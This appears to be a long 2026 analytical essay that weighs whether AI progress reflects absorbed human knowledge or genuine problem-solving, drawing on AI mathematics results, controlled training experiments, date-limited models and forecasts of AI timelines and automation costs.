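Anyone who makes this reply also has to account for human mathematicians. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, others had shown that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Wiles worked on that conjecture with tools from several established fields. Specialists checked his argument using what they already knew and found a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired. By the reply's standard, the proof was mostly recombination, yet nobody concludes that Wiles had merely absorbed a lot of mathematics.

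So if the reply is only that the ingredients were human, it proves too much. It is stronger as a claim about scale. Over two centuries, mathematicians went from elementary number theory to the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking distant fields, and created most of the concepts they needed along the way. Xie found no new theory of that kind in the October release, only devices within proofs. But most mathematicians never develop such a theory either, and comparing one company's release with two hundred years of work by a whole profession is uneven. The comparison leaves open whether models could build such a theory, and the proofs already show that they can do much of what an individual research mathematician does.

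### AlphaZero and machine search

Byrnes uses AlphaZero as the standard for real independence from human knowledge. It surpassed human players at chess and Go after only days of playing against itself. No language model has come close to doing the same in mathematics.

Part of the reason is that Go is unusually easy to learn without human examples. Every game ends with a winner, so even two players moving at random produce a result to learn from. In mathematics, a random string of symbols almost never proves anything. Go also has one fixed goal, whereas a mathematician has to decide which statements are worth proving, and a proof checker can only confirm that a proof is correct. Training on human writing gives a language model a place to start and some sense of which statements matter.

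An AI can arrive at familiar human ideas without learning them from people. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, also trained without human games, yet it worked out many patterns that Go players had already named. Some concepts are so useful that any strong learner will tend to find them. Language models have read the names and definitions, so we can't conclude that they found such concepts independently. Still, familiar concepts in an AI proof don't by themselves show that the model was only repeating what it had read.

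Systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve lie between absorbing human knowledge and learning to solve new problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve has found ways to multiply certain matrices with fewer multiplications, and it sped up the training of the language model it runs on. Cunningham also cites TTT-Discover, which improved on the best known results for one of Erdős's problems and wrote graphics-chip programs up to twice as fast as earlier ones. Aaronson notes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine more Erdős problems with proofs in Lean.

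Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed by AlphaEvolve. He expects large gains wherever there is a lot of algebra for a machine to work through, and doesn't think they show much about general intelligence. Demski, his opponent in the 2025 debate, wasn't surprised by it either, since a model that proposes sensible changes will obviously search better than one that proposes random ones. They have a point, because when a system tries thousands of candidates and keeps the one that scores best on a test, it is hard to tell how much the model contributed. This doubt applies much less to the Unique Games proof, where the new code had to satisfy several demanding conditions at once and few small changes to a known code would have improved its score along the way.

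### What sceptics said would impress them

Before these results, Benson-Tilsen had described in online discussions what kind of new concept would change his mind. Curvature was one of his examples: if geometers had learned one of their usual definitions of it from a language model, that would have impressed him. He would be alarmed if mathematicians started taking many concepts directly from models' reasoning and building theory on them. A new definition would not be enough by itself, because a short program can print thousands of definitions and a few will happen to be useful.

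Another participant in the discussion restated Benson-Tilsen's view as a prediction that is easier to check, which was that within three years no field would widely adopt a new concept from a language model. Wide adoption might mean that 10% of the people in the field used the concept or that a paper about it was widely cited. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, though he allowed for marginal cases. He has since said that models may form concepts in a partial or impoverished way.

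Mathematicians have begun to build on the models' ideas. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Will Sawin used the approach from the unit distance proof to find an even better arrangement of points, and he, Thomas Bloom and colleagues used similar techniques on the sum-product conjecture, another of Erdős's problems. Aaronson says that people did almost all the work on the sum-product result but were directly inspired by the model's proof. The October release used a lemma about simple logic circuits for circuits three layers deep. Xie then used the lemma to prove a result for circuits of every fixed depth of three or more.

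These are techniques rather than concepts on the level of curvature, and there are only a few so far. Benson-Tilsen asked for many reusable ideas, at something like the rate and quality of human scientists. That has not happened yet, although the October release is only two months old and mathematicians usually take years to adopt a concept.

### A discovery with a disputed source

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. This appears to be strong evidence that AI progress comes from learning to solve new problems, since no textbook described the system.

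Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, however, called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, in CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of copying deliberately, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had already said, in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

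Both sides could be telling the truth. The agents may have found the system independently, because anyone searching the same databases for the same kind of oddity could come across it. Scientists fairly often make the same discovery at the same time, and Minzer's team and OpenAI had just worked on neighboring conjectures in the same months. Or someone at Anthropic may have gotten a good idea of where to look from talks or rumors in the field and told the agents. In that case, a person supplied the most valuable piece of knowledge, even if the agents did all 20,000 hours of searching. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the result alone, but the instructions given to the agents and complete records of their search would help.

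Tracing ideas is difficult in mathematics too. Xie found that OpenAI's manuscript on a problem about charged particles leaves out closely related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim, which the published summary of the model's reasoning mentions six times. Someone who read only the manuscript could easily have credited the model with more than it invented. An idea's apparent absence from the literature doesn't guarantee that the model came up with it, because the idea may have reached the model through a conversation, a prompt or a paper that nobody thought to compare.

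### Checking answers without a proof checker

A proof's validity doesn't depend on its source, and mathematicians can often check it very quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that when a model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, others had verified it by the next morning. The copies of the model that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture could build on their first proof immediately because Lean had confirmed it.

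Reviewing is much less reliable when it depends on judgment, even in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes tests of OSVerify, an automated referee that runs on language models. OSVerify found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that the company's own reviewers had passed, though the main conclusions still held. In another case, GPT-6 Pro had repaired an earlier draft of a proof, and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong with the repaired version. OSVerify then found an error that invalidated the proof.

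In most sciences, every argument is in this position. Suppose a model produced 4,000 confident reports in such a field and, as with OpenAI's problems, 372 were right. A reviewer who accepted 90% of the right reports and 20% of the wrong ones would pass about 335 right reports and 726 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted reports would be false. To reduce the false share to one in ten, the reviewer could accept only about 1% of the wrong reports. Experiments can screen out wrong reports that reliably, but they are slow. Several weeks after Anthropic announced its enzyme system, nobody knew what the system does.

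## Experiments that control what a model has learned from

As with Anthropic's enzyme system, outsiders usually can't tell where a finished model's abilities came from. Developers usually add human text, paid demonstrations, computing power and RLVR together from one generation to the next. If every model with twice the human text also had twice the RLVR, a statistician could explain the scores equally well by crediting the whole improvement to either one.

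Comparing many models doesn't get around this. Some AI researchers have borrowed factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few underlying abilities from many test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant "ability" seemed to be little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. Gains in code repair are also hard to attribute to any single factor. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, point out that the best systems on SWE-bench also rely on agent loops, document search and extra computing at test time.

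Secrecy about training data makes it harder to tell what a model has learned from. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem*, a 2026 paper on new programming languages, tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, which are so new that the models' training data probably contained little of either. Neither is among the 358 languages that Alibaba lists as supported by its Qwen3 coding model. But the list doesn't show what was in the training data, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not check.

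The way out is to decide what a model learns from, or at least to look.

### Tracing answers to documents

In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents two language models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, had relied on for particular answers. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how much an answer's probability would change if a document had counted slightly more in training:

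$$\text{influence}(d)\approx \nabla\log p(\text{answer})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(d)$$

Each $\nabla$ is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to make the text more probable, and $H$ corrects for how sensitive the model's loss is to each adjustment. The influence is large when the adjustment that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from question to question. For simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents hardly ever contained the answer. They often showed how to do the calculation, in words or in code, and the same documents influenced many problems of the same type. So the models had learned methods as well as answers from people. That counts against the view that models absorb only answers, but it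 is what we would expect if they absorb human procedures. The researchers searched only five million documents, a small sample of the training data.

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) searched the whole pretraining corpus of SmolLM, a family of small open models, for passages close in meaning to what the models wrote. The models drew on much longer stretches of their training text than earlier studies had reported. The novelty of the output depended on the type of task, and fine-tuning the models to follow instructions increased it. However, a similar passage isn't necessarily the source, and a sentence unlike any in the corpus may just be wrong. Neither kind of tracing shows what RLVR adds, because in RLVR the model learns from attempts it writes itself.

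### Small models with known skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed nine open models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters through pretraining. The researchers tested the models at regular intervals on 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and on 38 tasks that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models mostly learned a chained task after its parts, and different models learned the tasks in much the same order. The researchers could predict fairly well how a model would learn a chained task from how it learned tasks with similar internal representations. Scores on most chained tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

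This fits the theory that models build combinations out of simpler skills, but the researchers only observed the models and did not remove "running" from the training text to see whether "RUNNING" disappeared too.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, gave them meaningless names and taught them one at a time to a model with 8 billion parameters. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had never seen, and it got better at chains of three or more. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew the individual steps of that task. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems produced none of these gains.

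This is some of the best controlled evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a reusable skill. But the task is a toy problem, and the human text the model learned from surely included the idea of doing one thing after another.

To test how much human text such transfer needs, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems set in one context, such as a zoo, with a few or none set in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning carried the reasoning over to the second context if about 1% of the pretraining problems came from it, but not if 0.1% or none did. If larger models behave the same way, they need human examples from a field but may need very few, which fits neither explanation well.

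### Models that stop in 1930

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious test in February 2026, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Telling a modern model to forget everything later doesn't reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes, so the test requires training a new model on old text.

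Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He then showed it evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible physical language with no grasp of the physics, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?").

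That failure provides almost no evidence. Hla's base model learned from only 22 billion tokens, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 36.7% on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gets about 25%. Nobody would expect a model that weak in basic science to arrive at general relativity. A success would have been hard to interpret too, because the elevator hint came from Einstein himself.

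The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Part of the remaining lead probably comes from errors in the transcription of the old texts. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

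They then tested whether a model trained on text from before digital computers could learn Python from a few examples in its prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few. Larger models solved more, but far fewer than their modern counterparts. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. The best case showed real but limited generalization. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote a function to reverse the shift by changing a plus to a minus.

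*talkie-1930-coder*, by the developer ricdomolm, extended the experiment by training both models on the same 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software. The 1930 model then repaired 4.5% of 446 real bugs (20 bugs), and its twin repaired 5.8% (about 26). Single runs of the 1930 model ranged from 16 to 23 bugs. So the twin's earlier training on the web, including code, gave it at most a small advantage once both models had trained on the repair records.

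Both models were very bad at the task, which left little room for a difference to show, so the result doesn't establish that only demonstrations matter. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters repaired 26.8% of bugs on a similar test after training on 400,000 demonstrations. That model had more demonstrations and almost certainly a much better start from pretraining, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

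Information from after the cutoff also gets into date-limited models. Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and has some information about the United Nations, because some documents in its training data carry the wrong date or a modern introduction. Luo and colleagues were more careful with their 1913 model. They removed library stamps and web addresses, and when they trained the model to answer questions, they accepted only answers that used words from a single old source, plus a short list of words like "the". As it should, the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1913, while a modern model assigns about equal probability to descriptions of events from any date. But stricter cleaning leaves less text to train on, and their corpus has 54 billion tokens.

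Some researchers don't think scale would help. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argued that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of proposing them, because Einstein had hardly any data to generalize from and assumptions can't be deduced. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it produced a different wrong law for each system, as 张 reports. That model had learned from orbits rather than from human text, so it is a poor stand-in for a language model that has read Newton. Mullainathan calls AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture a genuine conceptual advance that contains some small new abstractions, though it also drew together ideas from the literature. Nobody has yet trained a date-limited model strong enough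 to test the claim that models can't propose such assumptions.

### Invented and obscure languages

Testing a finished model on something its training data can't have covered well is much cheaper. FORM, a language for very long algebraic calculations, comes close to meeting that condition. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks without the documentation, not even the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. On more self-contained problems, the three best models each solved 7 to 9 of 22. Either their training data included some FORM code, or those problems required little knowledge of the language.

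The zero mostly shows that nobody can deduce a language's punctuation, so it supports the knowledge explanation less than it seems to. In Cunningham's terms, syntax is a telephone directory, meaning a set of facts that has to be looked up. A fair test of problem-solving therefore has to give the model the language's manual.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) reports such an experiment with Cangjie, a recent Chinese programming language. An agent that looked things up in the documentation, tried out code and checked the results did significantly better than models fine-tuned on the language or models given relevant passages from the manual. Trying things out therefore worked better than absorbing examples, at least for one language with good documentation.

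*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on five joke programming languages, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands. Public projects in these languages are between 340 and more than 60,000 times rarer than projects in Python, and no developer has a commercial reason to train on them. But their inventors deliberately made them hard to use, and even a person who knows Brainfuck perfectly works slowly in it. A low score could therefore reflect either lack of exposure or the difficulty of the languages themselves.

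A model can't have seen a newly invented language in its training data. *Talking with Oompa Loompas* (2025) tested whether models could learn one, Tinkatongue, by talking to a program that understood nothing else. The models failed to start a conversation within 100 replies. They are now over a year old, and it would be useful to repeat the test on each new generation, with a new language each time, and count the replies each model needs.

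### Can an imitator keep learning?

Byrnes makes an argument that such tests would not settle. Suppose a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, and its parameters change over a million rounds as it goes from hopeless to excellent. Suppose we then train a language model to imitate records of the whole process, and freeze the model's parameters. The model may imitate the program well at any given stage, but to imitate the improvement, it would have to reproduce, with fixed parameters and only its short-term activity, what the program achieved by changing its parameters a million times. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, except for a small number of learning steps.

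The same goes for imitating people. A model can sound like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't go through the years in which Joe builds a new field. Byrnes imagines sealing a population of geniuses in a data center for a hundred years. Human geniuses would come out with new sciences. He doubts that models with frozen weights would, however long their context windows, because he doesn't think a model could understand and build on a wholly unfamiliar science just from a textbook in its prompt.

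One objection is that the model's parameters don't have to stay frozen. The model can work something out in its context, write it down, train on what it wrote and start the next round from there. The company Sakana AI has already published a method that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's parameters. Byrnes replies that the continual learning in such a system comes from the program that collects data and updates the parameters, not from imitation.

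That answer saves his argument but removes most of its importance for forecasting. Developers care whether the whole system keeps learning, not which part deserves the credit, and RLVR already changes a model's parameters based on its own attempts. Byrnes himself says that his point is narrow and doesn't imply that language models can't lead to superintelligence. How far such a loop can get before it needs new human data remains an empirical question. His doubts about the textbook could also be tested by training a larger date-limited model, giving it a textbook on a later science and seeing whether it can do the exercises.

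### What would it cost to train for every job?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, drew a more alarming conclusion from Millidge's account. AI companies may have to teach skills one by one, he argued, but they have built a huge pipeline that finds a valuable skill models lack, builds the training for it and includes it in the next model. That pipeline could automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if models still learn far less efficiently than people. He wished for numbers on how much it would cost to train models for every major job as they are now trained for mathematics and coding, how fast that cost will fall as AI does more of the work, how far models already generalize, and whether they are generalizing more over time.

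Nobody has published good answers, but a rough calculation shows which of them matters most. Suppose there are 800 occupations, and the first costs $1 billion. If every occupation costs as much as the first, the total is $800 billion. If each costs a fraction $r$ less than the one before, the total is

$$\$1\text{ billion}\times\frac{1-(1-r)^{800}}{r}$$

| Fall in cost per occupation | Total cost | Years at $7 billion a year |
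|---|---|---|
| None | $800 billion | 114 |
| 0.5% | $196 billion | 28 |
| 1% | $100 billion | 14 |
| 5% | $20 billion | 3 |

The last column uses DePue's estimate of outside vendors' current sales, which could rise steeply. An error of a factor of two in the first figure would change the total by the same factor, but the total differs by a factor of 40 between no fall in costs and a 5% fall per occupation. Some fall is consistent with the knowledge explanation, because AI can help write tasks. A steep fall would be easier to explain if each skill also made the next one easier to learn.

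Dwarkesh Patel doubts that an occupation is the right unit. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist whose work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel argues that her job contains many such details, often particular to one laboratory, that building a training pipeline for each isn't worthwhile, and that people are valuable because they don't need one. If he is right, the list is far longer than 800 items, and only models that learn such details on the job will cover it.

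Kokotajlo's last two questions are hard for outsiders to answer because companies disclose little about their training data. He cites Claude's progress at Pokémon, apparently without training on it, as a sign of generalization, and the recent jumps on unfamiliar games suggest the same. He also asks whether how far a model generalizes depends only on how well it predicts text. If so, it would be hard to tell without an experiment whether a model was generalizing further or had just absorbed more text.

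### Where the predictions differ

| | Knowledge explanation | Problem-solving explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Much human data, no automatic check (e.g. business strategy) | Models improve in step with the data that developers buy | Models improve faster than the new data would explain, as skills carry over from checkable fields |
| An automatic check, little human data (e.g. a new programming language) | Little progress until someone writes examples | Fast progress once models can practice |
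| Removing a field's demonstrations | Most of the gain in that field disappears | Most of the gain remains, or returns after some practice |
| Examples each new model needs for a new skill | About as many as the last model needed | Fewer with each generation |

The first row is the least useful in practice. Without an automatic check, people have to judge the work, and they may mistake fluency for progress. The second row is better, but a developer can fill the gap with AI-written examples before anyone measures it. The third row would be the most direct test, and a university group with a research grant could easily afford it.

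### A feasible experiment

One experiment could train two models with 7 billion parameters each, one on an open corpus of about a trillion tokens and the other on the same corpus with three fields removed. The fields would be ones where a program can check the work: database queries in SQL, circuit designs in a hardware language, and four-part harmony, which has strict textbook rules. The removed text would include forum answers, textbooks and close relatives such as Python tools that imitate SQL, and other text of the same length would replace it. Training each model would take about 4 × 10²² operations, or roughly 30,000 hours on a modern AI chip. At $2.50 an hour, the pair would cost about $150,000.

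Researchers would next train two versions of each model. One would practice by RLVR on mathematics and ordinary programming, but never on the three test fields. The other would use the same amount of computing to imitate human solutions to the same problems. Researchers would then test all four versions on the three fields, giving each a manual and access to the checker so that none fails only because of a small syntax error, such as a missing comma. In a preliminary test without the manual, the models trained on the reduced corpus should score near zero, as happened with FORM. A higher score would mean that the removal had failed.

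The numbers here are invented, but they show the pattern each side should expect:

| Training | Knowledge explanation | Problem-solving explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Field removed, imitation elsewhere | 5% | 5% |
| Field removed, RLVR elsewhere | 8% | 40% |
| Field kept, imitation elsewhere | 45% | 25% |
| Field kept, RLVR elsewhere | 50% | 60% |

The second row matters most because it tests whether a model that has never seen SQL, but has practiced solving other problems, can work out SQL from the manual.

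Each model would then practice on the test fields with the checker but no solutions, and we would count the tasks it needs to reach 50%. If earlier RLVR on mathematics and programming cuts that number from 10,000 to 1,000, the model has become a better learner. If the number hardly changes, the model has improved only at mathematics and programming. Some of the three test fields are also more similar to mathematics and programming than others. Gains in SQL but not in harmony would mean that the skill is real but doesn't transfer to less similar fields, which is an answer to Kokotajlo's third question.

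A positive result would be hard to reconcile with the knowledge explanation. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because transfer might appear only in larger models. Also running everything at 1 billion parameters would show whether the values in the second row rise with model size, and a leading developer could repeat the experiment on a much larger model.

A cheap pilot could use the two 13-billion-parameter base models behind talkie, which are public. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page offers the modern one for controlled comparisons of this kind. The 1930 model's training data already excludes nearly all programming. Researchers could give that model RLVR on arithmetic and logic puzzles in the English of its day, then count how many Python examples it needs compared with a copy without RLVR.

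## What each explanation implies for AI timelines

Nobody has run such an experiment yet, so forecasters have to guess how far AI skills transfer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel challenges people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge work, within a few years. AI companies pay to train a long list of skills into each model before releasing it, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI isn't near if they won't.

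Some answer that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again at every company. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company, which models have no good way to pick up. Others answer that AI companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn like people. Patel replies that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides. Since AI companies train models to make slides anyway, he infers that they expect models to keep generalizing poorly.

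That inference is weak. A company that expects AGI in five years still has to pay for its chips until then, and customers will pay now for a model that makes good slides. The dilemma also leaves out gradual improvement, which Patel himself expects. He thought that companies would soon release models with an early form of on-the-job learning, that human-level on-the-job learning might take another 5 to 10 years, and that AGI would arrive within a decade or two. On that schedule, teaching models one skill at a time makes commercial sense for years.

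### Could a company teach every skill?

Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that Patel should consider the whole company rather than a single model. Some copies of a model would work for customers, others would study where those copies fail, and others would build RL environments to train the missing skills into the next version. The system might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn each skill and still learn it sooner.

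For example, suppose a person takes six months to learn a job, so the models need 500 years of experience. Ten thousand copies working at once would gather that in 18 days. But this requires 10,000 workplaces where the job is much the same, whereas the biologist in Patel's essay was judging slides prepared in a way particular to one laboratory. Kokotajlo gives another limit, that a company can't learn to win wars by sending 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

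How long the pipeline would take depends mainly on whether each skill makes the next one cheaper to teach. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of task, each costs $10 million to cover, and companies spend $10 billion a year. (All these numbers are invented.) The total is $100 billion, which takes 10 years. Now suppose the cost halves after every 2,000 kinds:

| Kinds of task | Cost of each | Total cost | Years |
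|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | $10 million | $20 billion | 2.0 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | $5 million | $10 billion | 1.0 |
| 4,001 to 6,000 | $2.5 million | $5 billion | 0.5 |
| 6,001 to 8,000 | $1.25 million | $2.5 billion | 0.25 |
| 8,001 to 10,000 | $0.63 million | $1.25 billion | 0.13 |
| All | | $38.75 billion | 3.9 |

Patel suspects that the list of tasks is longer than most people think. If so, falling costs matter even more. With 100,000 kinds of task, each at a constant cost, getting through the list takes 100 years. If the cost of each halves as in the table but never falls below $1 million, it takes 13 years.

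Rising budgets could have a similar effect. If the cost per kind of task stays at $10 million but spending doubles every year, companies cover the original 10,000 kinds in 3.4 years. They can't keep doubling their spending for long, though, and they would still have to pay for each new kind of task the economy produces.

Where an ability came from matters much less in this calculation. A model that learned bookkeeping entirely from human examples would be on the four-year path if it then needed half as many examples to learn auditing. If a model learned bookkeeping by trial and error but had to start from nothing with auditing, it would be on the ten-year path. People who favor the knowledge explanation usually expect little transfer, so they tend to predict the slower path, but a person can hold either belief without the other.

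### Automating AI research before everything else

Greenblatt expects models to automate AI research fairly soon despite their weak fluid intelligence, because companies train them heavily on the relevant tasks. A model trained this way could become an excellent AI researcher and still be bad at learning unfamiliar jobs.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026) gives dates for *parity*, the point at which a company would do better to lay off everyone working in a field than to go back to the AI of 2020.

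| Milestone | Greenblatt's forecast |
|---|---|
| Parity in AI research by the end of 2028 | 30% |
| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | 26% |
| Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 |
| Parity in the industries that AI depends on, and in war | Median late 2034 |

He had previously put the probability of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 15%. He changed his mind partly because he had seen models complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the models could easily check their own work. A model can write tests and then keep correcting its program until it passes. A bad decision does little harm, because the tests expose it.

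On other work, Greenblatt found that models often made poor choices or mistook poor results for good ones. When he had one try to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well, it made a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly through small adjustments. It was bad at finding ideas and at deciding which ones deserved time. He thinks this kind of judgment improves substantially more slowly than the general ability to do tasks, because it comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field.

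Critics have asked how models that rely on stored knowledge could give their successors better fluid intelligence. Greenblatt answers that enormous amounts of ordinary AI research would probably be enough. Much of the field's progress comes from trying a list of fairly obvious ideas, and models could do that without being brilliant. He expects models at that stage to match somewhat weaker human engineers at solving new problems within AI research.

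The 2026 essay *what if llms are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that if judgment lagged behind, models could reach a time horizon of one month and still be only an excellent team of assistants. Companies would have to wait for one expensive experiment after another, and models would help only moderately in choosing them. In this scenario, research might become ten times faster over several years of hard work, a much slower change than many forecasters expect.

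### Extending the time horizon to other work

Forecasters often extrapolate METR's time horizon, but its growth has varied widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using data up to mid-2025. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

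Suppose a model has a one-minute horizon in some field. Its horizon must double a little over 11 times to reach a 40-hour working week. At four months per doubling, that takes less than four years, but at 20 months it takes almost 19 years. Both paths are exponential, so a forecaster needs to know the doubling time to estimate when AI will automate the field.

METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which is some evidence against a general slowdown. But researchers choose benchmark tasks that are easy to run and score, and such tasks are also easy for developers to use in reinforcement learning. METR points out that management and nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

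How long a task takes a person is not always a good measure of its difficulty either. Models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. In a set of freelance programming jobs, the price a client had paid didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do the job.

Even within software, the horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated that models' horizons were about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's suite, and two to three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would then have a horizon of about six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the companies' tasks.

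A few long tasks can also move the estimate a lot. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of about the same length as a model's horizon, and the model solves eight of them. Its developer then trains it on similar tasks, and it solves 12. The odds of success rise from 2:3 to 3:2, a factor of 2.25. In METR's fits, doubling a task's length typically reduces the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8, so the horizon rises by

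$$2^{\,\ln 2.25/0.6}\approx 2.5$$

if those 20 tasks alone determine it. Four extra tasks would look like more than five months of progress at a doubling time of four months. The model might be no better at work that resembles the other 16.

Even with a perfect measurement, forecasters wouldn't know how long a horizon has to be for AI to replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that no finite horizon may be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether doublings will get faster. If doublings take four months each, the horizon grows about 1,000-fold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in the same period. An infinite horizon is conceivable because a model that always notices and repairs its mistakes could continue with a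 task indefinitely.

### When a trend fed by human examples would slow down

If models mostly absorb human knowledge, the horizon should keep growing as long as developers increase their supply of useful examples fast enough. In the earlier example, the failure rate fell with the square root of the amount of data, so a developer had to quadruple its data every year to double the horizon every year. Outside vendors now sell $7 billion of data a year. If spending started there and quadrupled every year, it would reach $1.8 trillion a year in four years. Developers could delay that by having AI write tasks or by finding better ways to use existing text, but they couldn't afford to keep quadrupling the data they buy.

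Progress would then slow rather than stop, even if spending never fell. Suppose a developer has 400 units of data and adds 300 units every year instead of quadrupling the total. The horizon would grow by 32% in the first year, 20% in the second and 14% in the third.

Developers may run out of general text before they run out of money. The essay on crystallized intelligence cites an Epoch AI estimate that they will exhaust that text sometime between 2026 and 2032. After that, growth would depend on which fields they bought data for.

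If AI progress came entirely from human examples, it would stop at tasks that require something no person knows how to do. METR's curve might not show this limit, because METR measures tasks by how long skilled people take to complete them. A model could learn from people to do longer and longer projects of a familiar kind, and its measured time horizon would keep rising even if it never did anything new.

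If models are getting better at solving new problems, progress could continue after spending on human data levels off, as long as developers had enough computing power and enough tasks whose results can be reliably checked. Progress would also spread to fields where nobody had bought data. If models improved as fast as ever in a year when developers bought no more human work than before, that would be good evidence for the problem-solving explanation, unless AI-written examples or larger training runs accounted for the improvement.

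### What happens when human examples run out

In September 2026, Forethought analyzed how a lack of data would affect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves AI software, the better software does research faster, and progress accelerates without many more chips. It concluded that a lack of data would slow the explosion but not stop it.

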